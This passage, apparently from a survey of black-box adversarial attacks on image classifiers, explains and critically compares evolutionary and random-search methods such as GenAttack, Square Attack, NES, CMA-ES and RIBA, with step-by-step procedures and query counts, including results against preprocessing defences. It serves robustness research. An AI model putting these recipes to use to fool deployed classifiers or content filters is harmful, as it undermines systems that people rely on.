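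A vulnerable pixel often has vulnerable neighbours, and differential evolution relies on this once its candidates start to cluster. Vargas and Su attribute the pattern to the structure of convolutional networks, where each unit takes in a small patch of the image, so adjacent pixels feed many of the same units.

Su and colleagues argued that their results count against Goodfellow and colleagues' explanation of adversarial examples, because changing one pixel can be enough, without many tiny changes adding up. This argument is weak because the successful changes on CIFAR-10 were large, moving each colour value by 123 to 145 brightness steps out of 255 on average. A linear model can also be vulnerable to both many tiny changes and one large change, as the four-input classifier is.

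### GenAttack, step by step

GenAttack works under an L∞ limit. Alzantot and colleagues describe these steps:

1. Make each candidate by adding a random amount between −ε and ε to every value in the seed.
2. Query the model with each candidate and calculate the log odds of the target class. Stop if the fittest candidate gets the target label.
3. Copy the fittest candidate into the next generation unchanged. This is called elitism, and it means the best fitness never gets worse.
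4. For every other place, pick two parents at random, with probabilities given by a softmax of their fitness.
5. Build a child by taking each value from one parent or the other.
6. Mutate the child. Each value has a probability ρ of receiving extra noise, drawn from between −αε and αε.
7. Clip the child so that no value is more than ε from the seed, then return to step 2 once the new generation is full.

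For ImageNet, the mutation settings start at ρ = 0.5 and α = 0.4. The search multiplies both by 0.9 whenever the best candidate goes 100 generations without improving, down to minimums of 0.1 and 0.15. Large mutations make quick progress at first but later do more harm than good, because they disrupt candidates whose values mostly help already.

The crossover step has a problem as printed. The paper gives the probability of taking a value from the first parent as

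p = F₁ / (F₁ + F₂)

where F₁ and F₂ are the parents' fitness values. Log odds are negative whenever the target's probability is below one half, which covers most of a typical targeted search. If the parents have fitness −1 and −4, the formula gives the better parent a probability of (−1)/(−5) = 0.2, so the child takes four fifths of its values from the worse one. If the values are 1 and −4, the result is −1/3, which isn't a probability at all.

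The formula would make sense if it used the parents' softmax selection probabilities instead of their raw fitness. In the first example, the better parent would then supply 95% of the child's values, assuming the softmax uses no extra scaling. Anyone rebuilding GenAttack from the paper should check this line against the released code.

### How many queries GenAttack saves

Alzantot and colleagues compared GenAttack mainly with ZOO (zeroth order optimization), which estimates the gradient from scores. ZOO raises one input value slightly, lowers it slightly, and queries the model both times. It uses the difference between the two results to estimate the slope for that value and adjusts the value accordingly, a process that is slow on large images.

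| Target model | L∞ limit | GenAttack success | GenAttack median queries | ZOO success | ZOO median queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 0.30 | 100% | 996 | 98% | 2,118,222 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.05 | 96.5% | 804 | 93.3% | 2,064,798 |
| ImageNet, Inception-v3 | 0.05 | 100% | 11,081 | 18% | 2,611,456 |

The medians cover only successful runs. GenAttack used a population of just six candidates. In a test on 20 images, larger populations needed fewer generations but more queries in total.

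The gap of more than 2,000 times in query counts on the small images overstates what evolution contributes, because the two attacks have different goals. GenAttack stops at the first success within the limit, while ZOO builds on Carlini and Wagner's attack, which also tries to make the L2 length of the change small. ZOO also estimates the gradient by measuring one value at a time, which takes unusually many queries. Two better gradient estimators came out at about the same time as GenAttack, and their median query counts on Inception-v3 were much closer to GenAttack's. AutoZOOM needed 13,099 queries, with changes far above GenAttack's limit, and a method by Ilyas and colleagues needed 14,737 at the same limit of 0.05. GenAttack needed 15% fewer queries than AutoZOOM and 25% fewer than the other method.

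Much of GenAttack's efficiency on ImageNet comes from searching on a coarse grid and shrinking the mutation settings as the search goes on. Without these additions, the genetic algorithm still succeeded on every image but took a median of 97,493 queries, almost nine times as many. Alzantot and colleagues added both at once, so we can't tell from the experiment how much each contributed.

### Defences that break gradients

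GenAttack doesn't need the score to change smoothly, which helps against defences that process the image before classifying it. One such defence reduces the bit depth, rounding each colour value to one of a few levels. If the levels are, say, eight brightness steps apart, a value changed very slightly usually rounds to the same level as before, so the score doesn't change and ZOO measures a slope of zero. GenAttack's mutations are large enough to move a value from one level to the next. Alzantot and colleagues found that ZOO succeeded on only 8% of ImageNet images against bit-depth reduction and on none against JPEG compression.

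| Defence | Images | L∞ limit | GenAttack success | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bit-depth reduction | CIFAR-10 | 0.05 | 93% | 2,796 |
| Bit-depth reduction | ImageNet | 0.05 | 95% | 16,301 |
| JPEG compression | CIFAR-10 | 0.15 | 88% | 3,541 |
| JPEG compression | ImageNet | 0.15 | 89% | 23,822 |
| Random pixel removal and repair | CIFAR-10 | 0.15 | 70% | 188,416 |

The JPEG results are less impressive than they look, because the limit was 0.15, three times as large as in the undefended tests. That lets each colour value move by up to 38 brightness steps. It's not clear how well the attack would have done against JPEG at 0.05.

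The last defence, total variance minimization, randomly drops half the pixels and reconstructs the image from the rest, so the same image gets a different score each time. Alzantot and colleagues queried every candidate 32 times and averaged the fitness. This takes 32 times as many queries and reduces the random variation in the score by a factor of √32, or about 5.7. They counted an attack as successful only if the model chose the target label three times in a row. Even without an attack, this defence cut the classifier's accuracy from 80% to 40% unless the model was retrained on processed images.

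GenAttack also reached a 95% success rate, with a median of 21,966 queries, against an Inception-v3 model trained partly on adversarial examples made using other networks.

### Changing a few pixels with fewer queries

An attack that may change several pixels has to choose which ones, and the number of possible combinations grows quickly with the number of pixels changed. A CIFAR-10 image has about 9.3 trillion different sets of five pixels, before any choice of colour. Gradients help little with this choice because they describe the effect of small changes to pixel values, while the attack replaces a few pixels entirely. *Sparse-RS* (2020) makes this argument for random search when only a few pixels may change.

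*EvoBA* (Ilie, Popescu and Stefanescu, 2021) uses a much simpler search than differential evolution. It keeps a single parent, which starts as the seed. In each generation it picks a random pixel and makes, say, 30 copies of the parent, each with a different random colour at that pixel. The copy with the lowest true-class probability becomes the next parent, and the search continues until the label changes.

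EvoBA cannot undo a bad choice. The best of the 30 copies becomes the parent even if it is worse than the previous parent. EvoBA also never restores a pixel, so the number of changed pixels grows with the number of generations.

EvoBA fooled a ResNet-50 on all 2,000 CIFAR-10 images tested, with an average of 179 queries. The average L0 was 17.7, which is about six pixels because the paper counts each colour value separately. On ImageNet, with 15 copies per generation, the attack fooled the network on all 50 images, with an average of 1,242 queries and about 82 changed pixels out of 50,176. EvoBA does not limit how much a chosen pixel changes.

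With more copies per generation, the search finds a better colour for each pixel, so it changes fewer pixels but needs more queries. On handwritten digits, going from 10 copies to 40 cut the average number of changed pixels from 29 to 22 and raised the number of queries from 301 to 894.

Ilie and colleagues also ran a random baseline that restarts from the seed after every failure and changes many pixels at once. It fooled the CIFAR-10 network on 69.5% of images and beat EvoBA at budgets below 112 queries, but its successful attacks changed about 32 pixels each, compared with six for EvoBA. If a tester only wants to know whether some sparse change fools the model, random guessing is enough for most images. Selection helps with the remaining 30% and with finding smaller changes.

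The claim that EvoBA is more query-efficient than AutoZOOM holds only for ImageNet, where AutoZOOM needed 1,695 queries. On digits and CIFAR-10, AutoZOOM's reported averages were 99 and 86 queries, lower than EvoBA's. The target networks also differed, so none of these comparisons is very reliable.

### When the starting pattern does most of the work

QuEry Attack, by Lapid and colleagues, goes back to changing many pixels under an L∞ limit. Its fitness function is the margin with a size penalty, as discussed earlier. It replaces GenAttack's random initial noise with vertical stripes one pixel wide, whose colour values are shifted by +ε or −ε. Mutations shift whole squares of pixels, which get smaller as the search goes on. To choose a parent, the algorithm draws 25 of the 70 candidates at random and takes the fittest.

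The reported query counts are very low. At a limit of 24/255, the median on all three ImageNet networks was one query. In those cases, the first striped image fooled the model, so no search was needed. At 6/255, the medians were 77 to 276 queries on ImageNet and 428 to 741 on CIFAR-10. With 70 candidates in each generation, these medians amount to roughly one to four generations on ImageNet and six to eleven on CIFAR-10.

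Evolution has little time to act in so few generations. The stripes and the square mutations both come from Square Attack, a random search without a population. Its medians on the same ImageNet networks were 86 to 263. Crossover and selection therefore probably contribute little to the result, at least on ImageNet. Lapid and colleagues themselves stress how much the starting pattern matters.

In their tests of image-processing defences on CIFAR-10, smoothing seems to have made the classifier easier to fool. At 6/255, the attack on an undefended Inception-v3 succeeded on 91% of images with a median of 428 queries, compared with 99% and a median of 6 when the pipeline smoothed each image first. Smoothing may have blurred the small images enough to bring them close to another class. The defended classifier still labelled all the seed images correctly, but it could have done so by only a small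 margin.

Adversarially trained models were harder to attack. Against one trained on CIFAR-10, the attack succeeded on 85% of images at a limit of 12/255, with a median of 487 queries. Lapid and colleagues don't report a result for this model at 6/255, the limit at which the other CIFAR-10 tests were most informative. Against one trained on ImageNet, the attack succeeded on 93.5% of images at 6/255, with a median of 1,187 queries, several times as many as it needed against the ordinary networks.

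### Searching for small and successful changes at once

EvoBA and the one-pixel attack limit the size of the change, while QuEry Attack penalizes it. Multi-objective search instead minimizes it as a second goal, which avoids having to choose a weight for the penalty.

The method depends on dominance. One candidate dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. The candidates that no other candidate dominates form the Pareto front. In the following example, the two objectives are the number of changed pixels and the margin. The margin here is the true class's probability minus the highest probability of any wrong class. Lower is better for both, and a margin below zero means the model misclassifies the image.

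| Candidate | Pixels changed | Margin | On the Pareto front? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0.60 | Yes |
| B | 5 | 0.10 | Yes |
| C | 6 | 0.25 | No, B is better on both |
| D | 9 | −0.02 | Yes |
| E | 12 | −0.40 | Yes |
| F | 14 | −0.10 | No, E is better on both |

A tester who wants the smallest successful change would choose D. A search that minimized the margin plus a penalty w for each changed pixel could not rank D first for any value of w, because D ranks above B only if w is below 0.03 and above E only if w is above about 0.127.

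The drawback is that candidates that are useless as attacks take up part of the population. A and B are on the front although neither fools the model. The unchanged seed would be on it too, because no candidate can change fewer pixels.

Bartlett, Liem and Panichella (2023) compared the two approaches directly in *On the Strengths of Pure Evolutionary Algorithms in Generating Adversarial Examples*. Each candidate in their attack is a variable-length list of changed pixels. To make a child, the algorithm adds pixels to the list, deletes one, or changes colours with the standard differential evolution formula, each with a probability of one third. One version uses only the model's scores. The other also minimizes the length of the list, by sorting parents and children into successive Pareto fronts and keeping the best 20.

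They attacked VGG16 ten times with each of 50 ImageNet photographs. The figures below are averages over the photographs, using the median run for each.

| Version | Pixels changed | Generations | Approximate queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores only | 67 | 32 | 640 |
| Scores and number of pixels | 54 | 90 | 1,800 |

Adding the second objective thus reduced the number of changed pixels by about a fifth but took nearly three times as many queries. It also made the attack less reliable. Across five networks, the scores-only version had a significantly higher success rate on 49 of 250 image-network pairs, while the two-objective version had a significantly higher rate on none. Bartlett and colleagues suspect that the two-objective version would catch up if it ran for more than their 400 generations.

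The seed photographs may have been easier to attack than average. Bartlett and colleagues kept only those that a related network classified correctly with a confidence between 0.8 and 0.9, partly because labels with higher confidence might be too hard to flip.

They also report that their attack did much better than BMI-FGSM, which uses differential evolution to approximate the direction of the gradient and succeeded on only 11 of the 50 photographs. That comparison isn't very informative, because they ran BMI-FGSM with 20 candidates although they say it needs hundreds. Its code also labelled a photograph of a grey fox as a garbage truck before the attack began.

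Large images are difficult for multi-objective search because they have so many pixels to choose from. Wang and colleagues use a second model, which the attacker owns, to compute which parts of the image that model relies on for its prediction, and let the search change only those pixels. They report success rates of almost 100% on ImageNet. Their only limit on the perturbation is the valid range of pixel values, so a high success rate is expected, and the size of the changes matters more.

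Even a few changed pixels are easy to spot if their colours are glaring. Williams and Li (2023), in *Black-Box Sparse Adversarial Attack via Multi-Objective Optimisation*, criticize earlier sparse attacks for allowing changes of any size to the pixels they choose. Their own attack tries to keep both the number of pixels and the size of the changes small. For comparison, they adapted Sparse-RS to several objectives by accepting a new candidate only if it dominates the current one. This rule is simple and needs no population, but it can never accept an extra pixel in return for a better score, so the search has to start with the most pixels it will ever use.

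## Evolution strategies and random search, and how the methods compare

Genetic algorithms and differential evolution build new candidates from old ones. An evolution strategy draws candidates at random around a central point and uses their scores to decide where to move that point. Random search, which is simpler still, keeps one perturbation, tries a random change to it, and accepts the change if the fitness improves.

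### Estimating a gradient from random pairs

*Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues, 2018) used natural evolution strategies (NES) to estimate the gradient that a white-box attacker would calculate. The goal of NES is to raise the average fitness F over a cloud of images x + σu near an image x, rather than the fitness at x alone. Each number in the random pattern u comes from a standard bell curve, and σ sets the cloud's width.

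Moving x shifts the whole cloud. The derivative of a bell curve's density with respect to its centre is the density times u/σ, so the gradient of the average is

∇E[F(x + σu)] = (1/σ) · E[F(x + σu) · u]

The right-hand side needs only scores. The attacker multiplies each random pattern by the score it gets and averages the results. Since u and −u are equally likely, the attacker can query both and use the difference. With n pairs, the estimate is

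ĝ = 1/(2nσ) · Σ uᵢ [F(x + σuᵢ) − F(x − σuᵢ)]

Pairing cancels the part of the score that both images share. Ilyas and colleagues set σ to 0.001, so without pairing, a constant score of 0.5 would add random noise on the order of 500 to every value in each pattern's contribution.

Two pairs are enough to show the method on the four-input classifier, which has weights (2, −1, 3, −2) and a margin of 1.0. To keep the arithmetic simple, let F be the margin, let σ = 0.1, and let the patterns contain only 1 and −1.

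- The pattern (1, 1, 1, −1) gives a margin of 1.6, and its opposite gives 0.4. The slope is 1.2/0.2 = 6, so this pair contributes (6, 6, 6, −6).
- The pattern (1, −1, −1, 1) gives 0.8, and its opposite gives 1.2. The slope is −2, so this pair contributes (−2, 2, 2, −2).

The average is (2, 4, 4, −4), which has the right sign for every input except the second. Moving each input by ε against its estimated sign lowers the margin by 6ε, compared with 8ε for the best possible step.

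The estimate gets worse as the image gets larger. For a linear fitness with gradient g and d input values, the expected squared error from n pairs is (d + 1)/n times the squared length of g. Keeping the same relative error on a 224-by-224 photograph as on a CIFAR-10 image therefore takes 49 times as many pairs. *Revisiting derivative-free optimization algorithms in the context of black-box adversarial attacks* (Royer, 2026) presents a similar result for finding a point where the slope is nearly zero. The best known bound on the number of queries grows with d² for searches that use fixed directions and with d for searches that use random ones. Searching in random subspaces doesn't remove this dependence on d.

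Ilyas and colleagues used 50 queries per step, in 25 pairs, on Inception-v3 images with 268,203 values. By the formula above, the error is about 100 times as long as the gradient. They cite a theorem to argue that the estimate is about as long as the true gradient. With so few samples, however, the theorem can only apply to the list of slopes measured along the random patterns, and the estimate in pixel space is far too long.

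The attack works anyway because it uses only the estimate's signs. If all the slopes are about the same size, 25 pairs give the right sign for roughly 50.4% of the values. This is only slightly better than chance, but the advantage recurs at every step, while the errors vary and partly cancel. The attack also uses momentum, which blends each estimate with earlier ones, and clips the image back inside the limit after each step.

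With random target classes and an L∞ limit of 0.05, the NES attack succeeded on 99.2% of 1,000 ImageNet images, with a median of 11,550 queries. At the price Ilyas and colleagues quote for one commercial classifier in 2018, these queries would have cost about $22. The GenAttack paper reports a 25% advantage over NES in query count, but the advantage is 4% when each method's figure comes from the paper that introduced it.

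They also adapted NES to a service that returns only the top class and its score. The search starts from a photograph of the target class, so the target already has a score, and alternates between moving towards the seed image and raising the target's score. The attack succeeded on 93.6% of images, with a median of 49,624 queries. They also got Google Cloud Vision, which returned scores for a varying list of labels, to label a photograph of skiers as "dog" with a perturbation limit of 0.1.

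### Learning which changes work together

NES draws every value independently, while the covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy (CMA-ES) learns which values should change together. It draws candidates from a bell-shaped distribution with mean m, overall step size σ and covariance matrix C. Each off-diagonal entry of C describes how two values vary together. The two values tend to move in the same direction if the entry is positive and in opposite directions if it is negative.

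Each generation goes as follows, in the version that Luo and colleagues describe:

1. Draw the candidates and query the model with each.
2. Rank them and keep the best, for instance the top half.
3. Move m towards a weighted average of the best candidates.
4. Update C using the steps y = (candidate − m)/σ that led to the best candidates. The main update is C ← (1 − c)C + c Σ wᵢ yᵢyᵢᵀ, where c is a learning rate and the weights wᵢ add up to one.
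5. Stretch C further along the path that m has followed over recent generations, and adjust σ.

On the four-input classifier with the extra term 40·δ₁δ₃, crossover failed because it separated changes to the first and third inputs that helped only when they had opposite signs. Updating C can make such paired changes more likely. Suppose that C starts with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, that c is 0.2, and that the best step for those two inputs is (1, −1). The update sets their covariance to −0.2, so the next generation moves them in opposite directions 56% of the time instead of 50%. After five generations with the same best step, the share is 73%.

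A full matrix is impractical for large images. For a photograph with 150,528 values, C has 11.3 billion distinct entries, which take up about 45 gigabytes, and the algorithm has to compute the matrix's square root to draw candidates. A budget of 10,000 queries also provides far too little information to estimate so many entries.

One remedy is to keep only the diagonal of C, which gives each value its own step size but no longer records which values tend to change together. Another is to search for a perturbation on a coarse grid and enlarge it to the size of the image. On a 32 by 32 grid with three colours, the full matrix has 4.7 million distinct entries. A computer can handle that many, but 10,000 queries are far too few to determine them.

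### Tiles, and what random noise does alone

In *Yet Another but More Efficient Black-box Adversarial Attack*, Meunier, Atif and Teytaud (2019) compared several searches on such grids, whose cells they call tiles. Every pixel in a tile gets the same change. They first tried a single random pattern, with each tile set to +ε or −ε, and it fooled ImageNet classifiers surprisingly often at ε = 0.05. The most effective number of tiles was the same for all three networks and every noise level they tried.

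They then ran each search on 10,000 images against Inception-v3, with 50 tiles per side and up to 10,000 queries. The reported averages evidently leave out failed runs, so the last column includes them, counting each as 10,000 queries.

| Search | Success rate | Median queries, successes only | Average queries, failures included |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh random patterns | 38.2% | 5 | 6,381 |
| Differential evolution | 76.0% | 149 | 2,931 |
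| (1+1)-ES, bell-curve steps | 92.8% | 66 | 1,333 |
| (1+1)-ES, Cauchy steps | 97.3% | 63 | 766 |
| CMA-ES, diagonal matrix | 98.7% | 191 | 745 |
| CMA-ES, full matrix | 99.2% | 259 | 705 |

The (1+1)-ES has one parent and one child, and the child replaces the parent if it is at least as good. The step size doubles after each success and shrinks by a factor of 2^(1/4) after each failure, so it has no net change when one try in five succeeds. Steps drawn from a Cauchy distribution are usually moderate but occasionally very large, which helps because good perturbations have many values at the limit of the allowed range.

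These searches used only the true class's probability as their fitness. When Meunier and colleagues switched to the margin, the Cauchy version improved the most. Its average, including failures, fell to 463 queries, compared with 604 for diagonal CMA-ES and 548 for full-matrix CMA-ES. Whether using a population looks worthwhile in this test therefore depends on the choice of fitness.

The full matrix helped much more with targeted attacks. With up to 100,000 queries, it succeeded on all 1,000 images, compared with 94.0% for the diagonal version and 83.2% for the Cauchy (1+1)-ES. This may be because the matrix needs thousands of queries to become useful, and an untargeted search has usually ended by then.

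Qiu, Custode and Iacca (2021), in *Black-box adversarial attacks using Evolution Strategies*, reported a much larger advantage for CMA-ES. They searched a 32-by-32 colour grid with up to 10,000 queries.

| Test | (1+1)-ES | NES | CMA-ES |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, ε = 0.05 | 80.2% | 94.9% | 100% |
| Inception-v3, ε = 0.05 | 69.5% | 86.9% | 98.9% |
| ResNet-50, ε = 0.05 | 70.7% | 89.8% | 99.9% |
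| ResNet-50, ε = 0.01 | 22.1% | 35.7% | 83.5% |
| ResNet-50, targeted | 6.2% | 4.2% | 77.1% |

CMA-ES had 25 candidates per generation, and Qiu and colleagues suggest that the population may explain its success. The comparison can't show this, because CMA-ES also adapts its covariance matrix and the other two methods don't. They ran NES with a population of one, while the original attack used 50 queries per step. Their (1+1)-ES also did much worse on Inception-v3 than the bell-curve version in the previous table, at the same limit and budget, so something in the setup seems to have hurt its performance.

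One candidate is the starting noise. They drew it from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 and clipped it to ±0.05, so 96% of the values start at the limit. If the search keeps the unclipped values, most small mutations change nothing in the image.

The same starting noise explains why the medians were so low. On VGG-16, all three methods had a median of three queries, so random blocks at ±ε were enough for at least half the images. The results at ε = 0.01 and for targeted attacks are more informative about the algorithms.

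### SimBA and Square Attack

SimBA picks one pattern at random from a fixed set, such as single pixels or smooth waves. It adds a small amount of the pattern to the image and keeps the change if the true class's probability falls. Otherwise it tries subtracting the same amount, and if that fails too, it moves on to another pattern.

The patterns are at right angles to one another, so after k accepted steps of size s, the perturbation's L2 length is s√k. This keeps perturbations small but makes the search slow. With steps of 0.2, reaching an L2 limit of 5 takes 625 accepted steps. Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019) add in *Square Attack* that SimBA can't undo a bad step, because no other pattern in the set can cancel it.

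Square Attack uses the whole limit from the start. Its L∞ version works like this:

1. Cover the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide, setting each colour value in a stripe to +ε or −ε at random.
2. Choose a random position for a square. At first, the square covers 5% of the image, which is 50 by 50 pixels on a 224-pixel-wide photograph.
3. For each of the three colours, change the perturbation throughout the square to either +ε or −ε.
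4. Query the model once, and keep the new version only if the margin has fallen.
5. Repeat until the label changes or the budget runs out. The square's area halves after 10, 50, 200 and 1,000 steps, then three more times at intervals of 2,000 from step 2,000 to step 6,000 with a further halving at 8,000, by which time it is about 3 by 3 pixels.

The values ±ε follow from the earlier linear arithmetic, where the worst change under L∞ moves every value as far as allowed. The worst change for a deep network may not do this, and restricting a search to the two extremes can make it less reliable. When Meunier and colleagues restricted diagonal CMA-ES this way, the median number of queries for untargeted attacks fell from 191 to 38, but the success rate for targeted attacks fell from 94.0% to 64.2%.

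Squares suit convolutional networks because each unit in the first layer computes a weighted sum over a small square patch of pixels. A change can affect the unit most when it covers the whole patch, and for a given number of changed pixels, a square contains the most whole patches. With 36 pixels and 3-by-3 patches, a 6-by-6 square contains 16 whole patches and a 4-by-9 rectangle contains 14. A 2-by-18 strip contains none, and scattered pixels usually contain none either.

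This argument explains the shape but not the uniform colour, because the positive and negative weights of an edge-detecting unit can cancel over a uniform patch. Andriushchenko and colleagues justify the uniform colour by experiment. They tested each choice separately on ResNet-50 at ε = 0.05, and every version fooled the network on all the images.

| Pixels changed at each step | Signs | Start | Average queries | Median queries |
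|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scattered | Random for each value | Stripes | 401 | 48 |
| Scattered | Same within each colour | Stripes | 339 | 53 |
| Square | Random for each value | Stripes | 153 | 15 |
| Rectangle | Same within each colour | Stripes | 93 | 16 |
| Square | Same within each colour | Random noise | 91 | 26 |
| Square | Same within each colour | Stripes | 73 | 11 |

Most of the gain comes from changing a connected block in a uniform colour. Using squares instead of rectangles saves only 20 more queries on average, and the stripes save 18.

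On Inception-v3 at the same limit, Square Attack failed on 0.3% of images and averaged 197 queries per success. Full CMA-ES failed on 0.8% and averaged 630 queries, or 491 with the margin as its fitness. On VGG-16, Square Attack's median was one query, so the stripes alone fooled the network on at least half the images.

The L2 version of Square Attack has to shrink one part of the perturbation before it can enlarge another. At an L2 limit of 5, it failed on 7.1% of images on Inception-v3, compared with 35.5% for SimBA using smooth waves. On images where these two attacks and a third all succeeded, Square Attack needed a median of 181 queries and SimBA needed 552.

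### Seven optimisers on the same images

Zarzecki and Arabas compared seven population methods without any of these shortcuts. Each method searched over every pixel, starting from uniform random noise, and ran with default settings and 500 candidates for up to 500 generations. The methods were a genetic algorithm, standard differential evolution (DE), three self-adjusting versions of DE (JADE, SADE and SHADE), the grey wolf optimiser (which moves candidates towards the three best) and INFO (which uses weighted averages of candidates).

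At ε = 0.01, almost no attacks succeeded on CIFAR-10 and none succeeded on ImageNet. The table shows CIFAR-10 success rates at the larger limits, both without a size penalty and with a penalty weight of 0.1.

| Optimiser | ε = 0.1, no penalty | ε = 0.1, penalty | ε = 0.2, no penalty | ε = 0.2, penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic algorithm | 24.7% | 61.0% | 57.1% | 97.4% |
| SHADE | 26.0% | 40.3% | 55.8% | 89.6% |
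| JADE | 27.3% | 50.6% | 54.5% | 81.8% |
| DE | 28.6% | 59.7% | 59.7% | 74.0% |
| SADE | 28.6% | 37.7% | 55.8% | 66.2% |
| Grey wolf | 1.3% | 32.5% | 10.4% | 62.3% |
| INFO | 26.0% | 26.0% | 53.2% | 53.2% |

The CIFAR-10 percentages are all multiples of 1/77, which implies a test set of 77 images. The ImageNet rates are multiples of 5%, which implies 20 images. The genetic algorithm's lead over SHADE at ε = 0.2 is therefore six images, and a gap of ten percentage points on ImageNet is only two images.

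The CIFAR-10 runs without a penalty probably found only what was already in their random starting noise. Nearly every ImageNet success without a penalty also came at the first step, and the final fitness values are consistent with this explanation. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.2, the genetic algorithm typically reduced the true class's probability to about 18% without the penalty and about 4% with it. A working search without the penalty should have done at least as well as one with it, because it didn't also have to keep the perturbation small.

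The size of the perturbations is weaker evidence. The genetic algorithm's successful perturbations were close to ε/√3 per value, the typical size of untouched uniform noise, but this was also true with the penalty, when the search clearly made progress. The grey wolf results are stronger evidence than the genetic algorithm's. The standard grey wolf algorithm scatters candidates around its three leaders and shrinks the scatter to zero by the end of the run, so each candidate ends at the leaders' average. The average of three independent noise patterns has a typical size of ε/3, and the successful perturbations without a penalty were almost exactly that size. This would happen if the run lasted only one generation, which would also explain the low success rate, because averaging weakens the noise.

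If so, the columns without a penalty are a useful baseline for random noise. At ε = 0.2, random noise alone was enough for about 55% of the images. The genetic algorithm's search added about 40 percentage points to that, and INFO's search added none.

The numbers that the paper reports as "queries" before the first success must be generations, since they start at one and each generation tests 500 candidates. The genetic algorithm's average of 4.2 at ε = 0.2 is therefore about 2,100 queries, and its average of 11.2 at ε = 0.1 is about 5,600.

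### A search that learns from its old answers

Most of these methods make little use of a query's result after choosing the next move. *Reinforcement Learning Inspired Black-box Adversarial Attacks for Computer Vision* (Krone, Hoemann and Hallerbach, 2026) describes RIBA, an attack that stores every query result and trains a small network, the critic, to predict the fitness of a new perturbation. RIBA also keeps a mean and a spread for each value of the perturbation, much like diagonal CMA-ES. After each query, it updates the critic 40 times and then uses the critic's predictions to adjust the means and spreads 120 times, without querying the target again.

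Krone and colleagues compared RIBA with Square Attack and SimBA, using limits of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 0.05 on ImageNet. The query counts cover successful runs.

| Target | Attack | Success rate | Average queries | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | RIBA | 100% | 107 | 50 |
| | Square Attack | 100% | 147 | 67 |
| | SimBA | 99.8% | 233 | 116 |
| Inception-v3, ImageNet | RIBA | 99.2% | 239 | 66 |
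| | Square Attack | 99.6% | 221 | 31 |
| | SimBA | 84.8% | 1,567 | 1,021 |
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet | RIBA | 100% | 311 | 79 |
| | Square Attack | 99.9% | 204 | 102 |
| | SimBA | 80.4% | 1,154 | 690 |

RIBA's clearest win is on the ResNet-18, the network on which Krone and colleagues tuned its settings. Square Attack's median was three times as high on ViT-B/16 as on Inception-v3. This fits the idea that its stripes and squares suit convolutional networks, since ViT-B/16 is a transformer and doesn't use a convolutional network's overlapping patches. Square Attack still had a lower average than RIBA on ViT-B/16.

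RIBA needed fewer queries than Square Attack on difficult images, averaging 2,069 compared with 2,779 on the hardest 5% for Inception-v3. It also fooled an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model on 18 of 100 images, the same number as a white-box attack with 10,000 gradient steps. That test didn't include Square Attack, so the result doesn't show that learning helped.

Much of RIBA's efficiency depends on its fitness function. When Krone and colleagues removed the logarithms from the margin, the average number of queries on CIFAR-10 rose from 107 to 579. Cutting the updates per query from 120 to 20 raised the average only from 107 queries to 120.

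Royer reports early results for another way to shorten the search, which builds the perturbation from a few products of a row pattern and a column pattern. For one colour of a CIFAR-10 image, each product takes 64 numbers instead of 1,024. A fixed set of directions worked well with very few products, but random directions worked better with more. The test covered only 75 images, with a budget of 30,720 queries for each.

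### Whether a population is worth its queries

The main argument for using a population of candidates is that a single candidate can get stuck at a local optimum, a point that no small change improves even though better solutions exist elsewhere. Zarzecki and Arabas tested for this with the simple local search described earlier, which raises one value at a time until the label changes and then shrinks each change as far as it can. They concluded that the problem has many local optima, because repeated runs on the same image produced different perturbations of varying quality.

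Different results don't prove this, however, because that search changes one value at a time and so can give different results even on a linear model. On the four-input classifier, one run might raise only the fourth input, by just over 0.5, and another only the second, by just over 1. Both runs stop there because shrinking either change restores the correct label. But every weighted average of the two changes also fools the classifier, and some of these averages are smaller than either change.

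For untargeted attacks on ordinary convolutional networks, the evidence favours searching with a single candidate instead of a population. Square Attack used fewer queries than CMA-ES and failed less often. The Cauchy (1+1)-ES also used fewer total queries than CMA-ES once both used the margin, although it failed on slightly more images.

The results are closer on harder problems. Meunier and colleagues attacked an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network at ε = 0.031, with up to 20,000 queries. Full CMA-ES succeeded on 40.2% of images and the Cauchy (1+1)-ES on at most 31.7%. The Parsimonious attack, which keeps one perturbation and flips blocks between +ε and −ε on an increasingly fine grid, reached 42%. It also matched CMA-ES's 100% success rate on targeted ImageNet attacks, with 8% more queries on average. On these problems, CMA-ES clearly beats a simple single-candidate search but has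 no clear advantage over a well-designed one like the Parsimonious attack.

Restarts are another way to escape a local optimum. Andriushchenko and colleagues ran Square Attack up to 50 times per image, with 20,000 queries each time, on an adversarially trained digit classifier. This lowered the classifier's robust accuracy to 88.25%, compared with 88.13% for the best white-box attack at the time. A tester who can make a million queries per image may do as well with restarts as with a population.

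Few studies test population size. Luo and colleagues compared populations of 25 and 100 candidates, running each attack until it succeeded. With CMA-ES, the larger population produced larger perturbations on handwritten digits (an average L2 length of 1.83 instead of 1.46) but smaller ones on CIFAR-10 (2.83 instead of 3.43). With a genetic algorithm and two other evolution strategies, which they tested only on digits, the larger population produced smaller perturbations. They don't report the number of queries, so the improvements may only reflect more searching. A fair test would vary only the population size and give every run the same total number of queries.

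Population methods have an advantage when the model can process many queries at once. RIBA normally submits one image at a time, but Krone and colleagues also tested it with batches. With batches of eight, the average number of calls to the model fell from 107 to 24, while the number of images submitted rose to about 190. With batches of 64, it took 13 calls and about 830 images. Any population method can submit a whole generation together, although they present this as unique to RIBA. Batching suits a developer testing a model on their own hardware, where waiting time matters more than the number of queries, but a customer who pays for each image would do better submitting one at a time.

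## Searching with labels only, or with a substitute model

Every search in the last two sections compared candidates by their scores. With labels only, that comparison fails almost everywhere, because labels differ only across the decision boundary, where the margin is zero. For example, the two queries in the first NES pair on the four-input classifier have margins of 1.6 and 0.4. The classifier would label both as class A, so the measured slope would be zero.

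### Starting on the wrong side

Most label-only attacks start from an image that the model already misclassifies, however different it is from the seed, and move it towards the seed while keeping it misclassified. An untargeted attack can usually start from random noise, and a targeted attack can start from any image of the target class.

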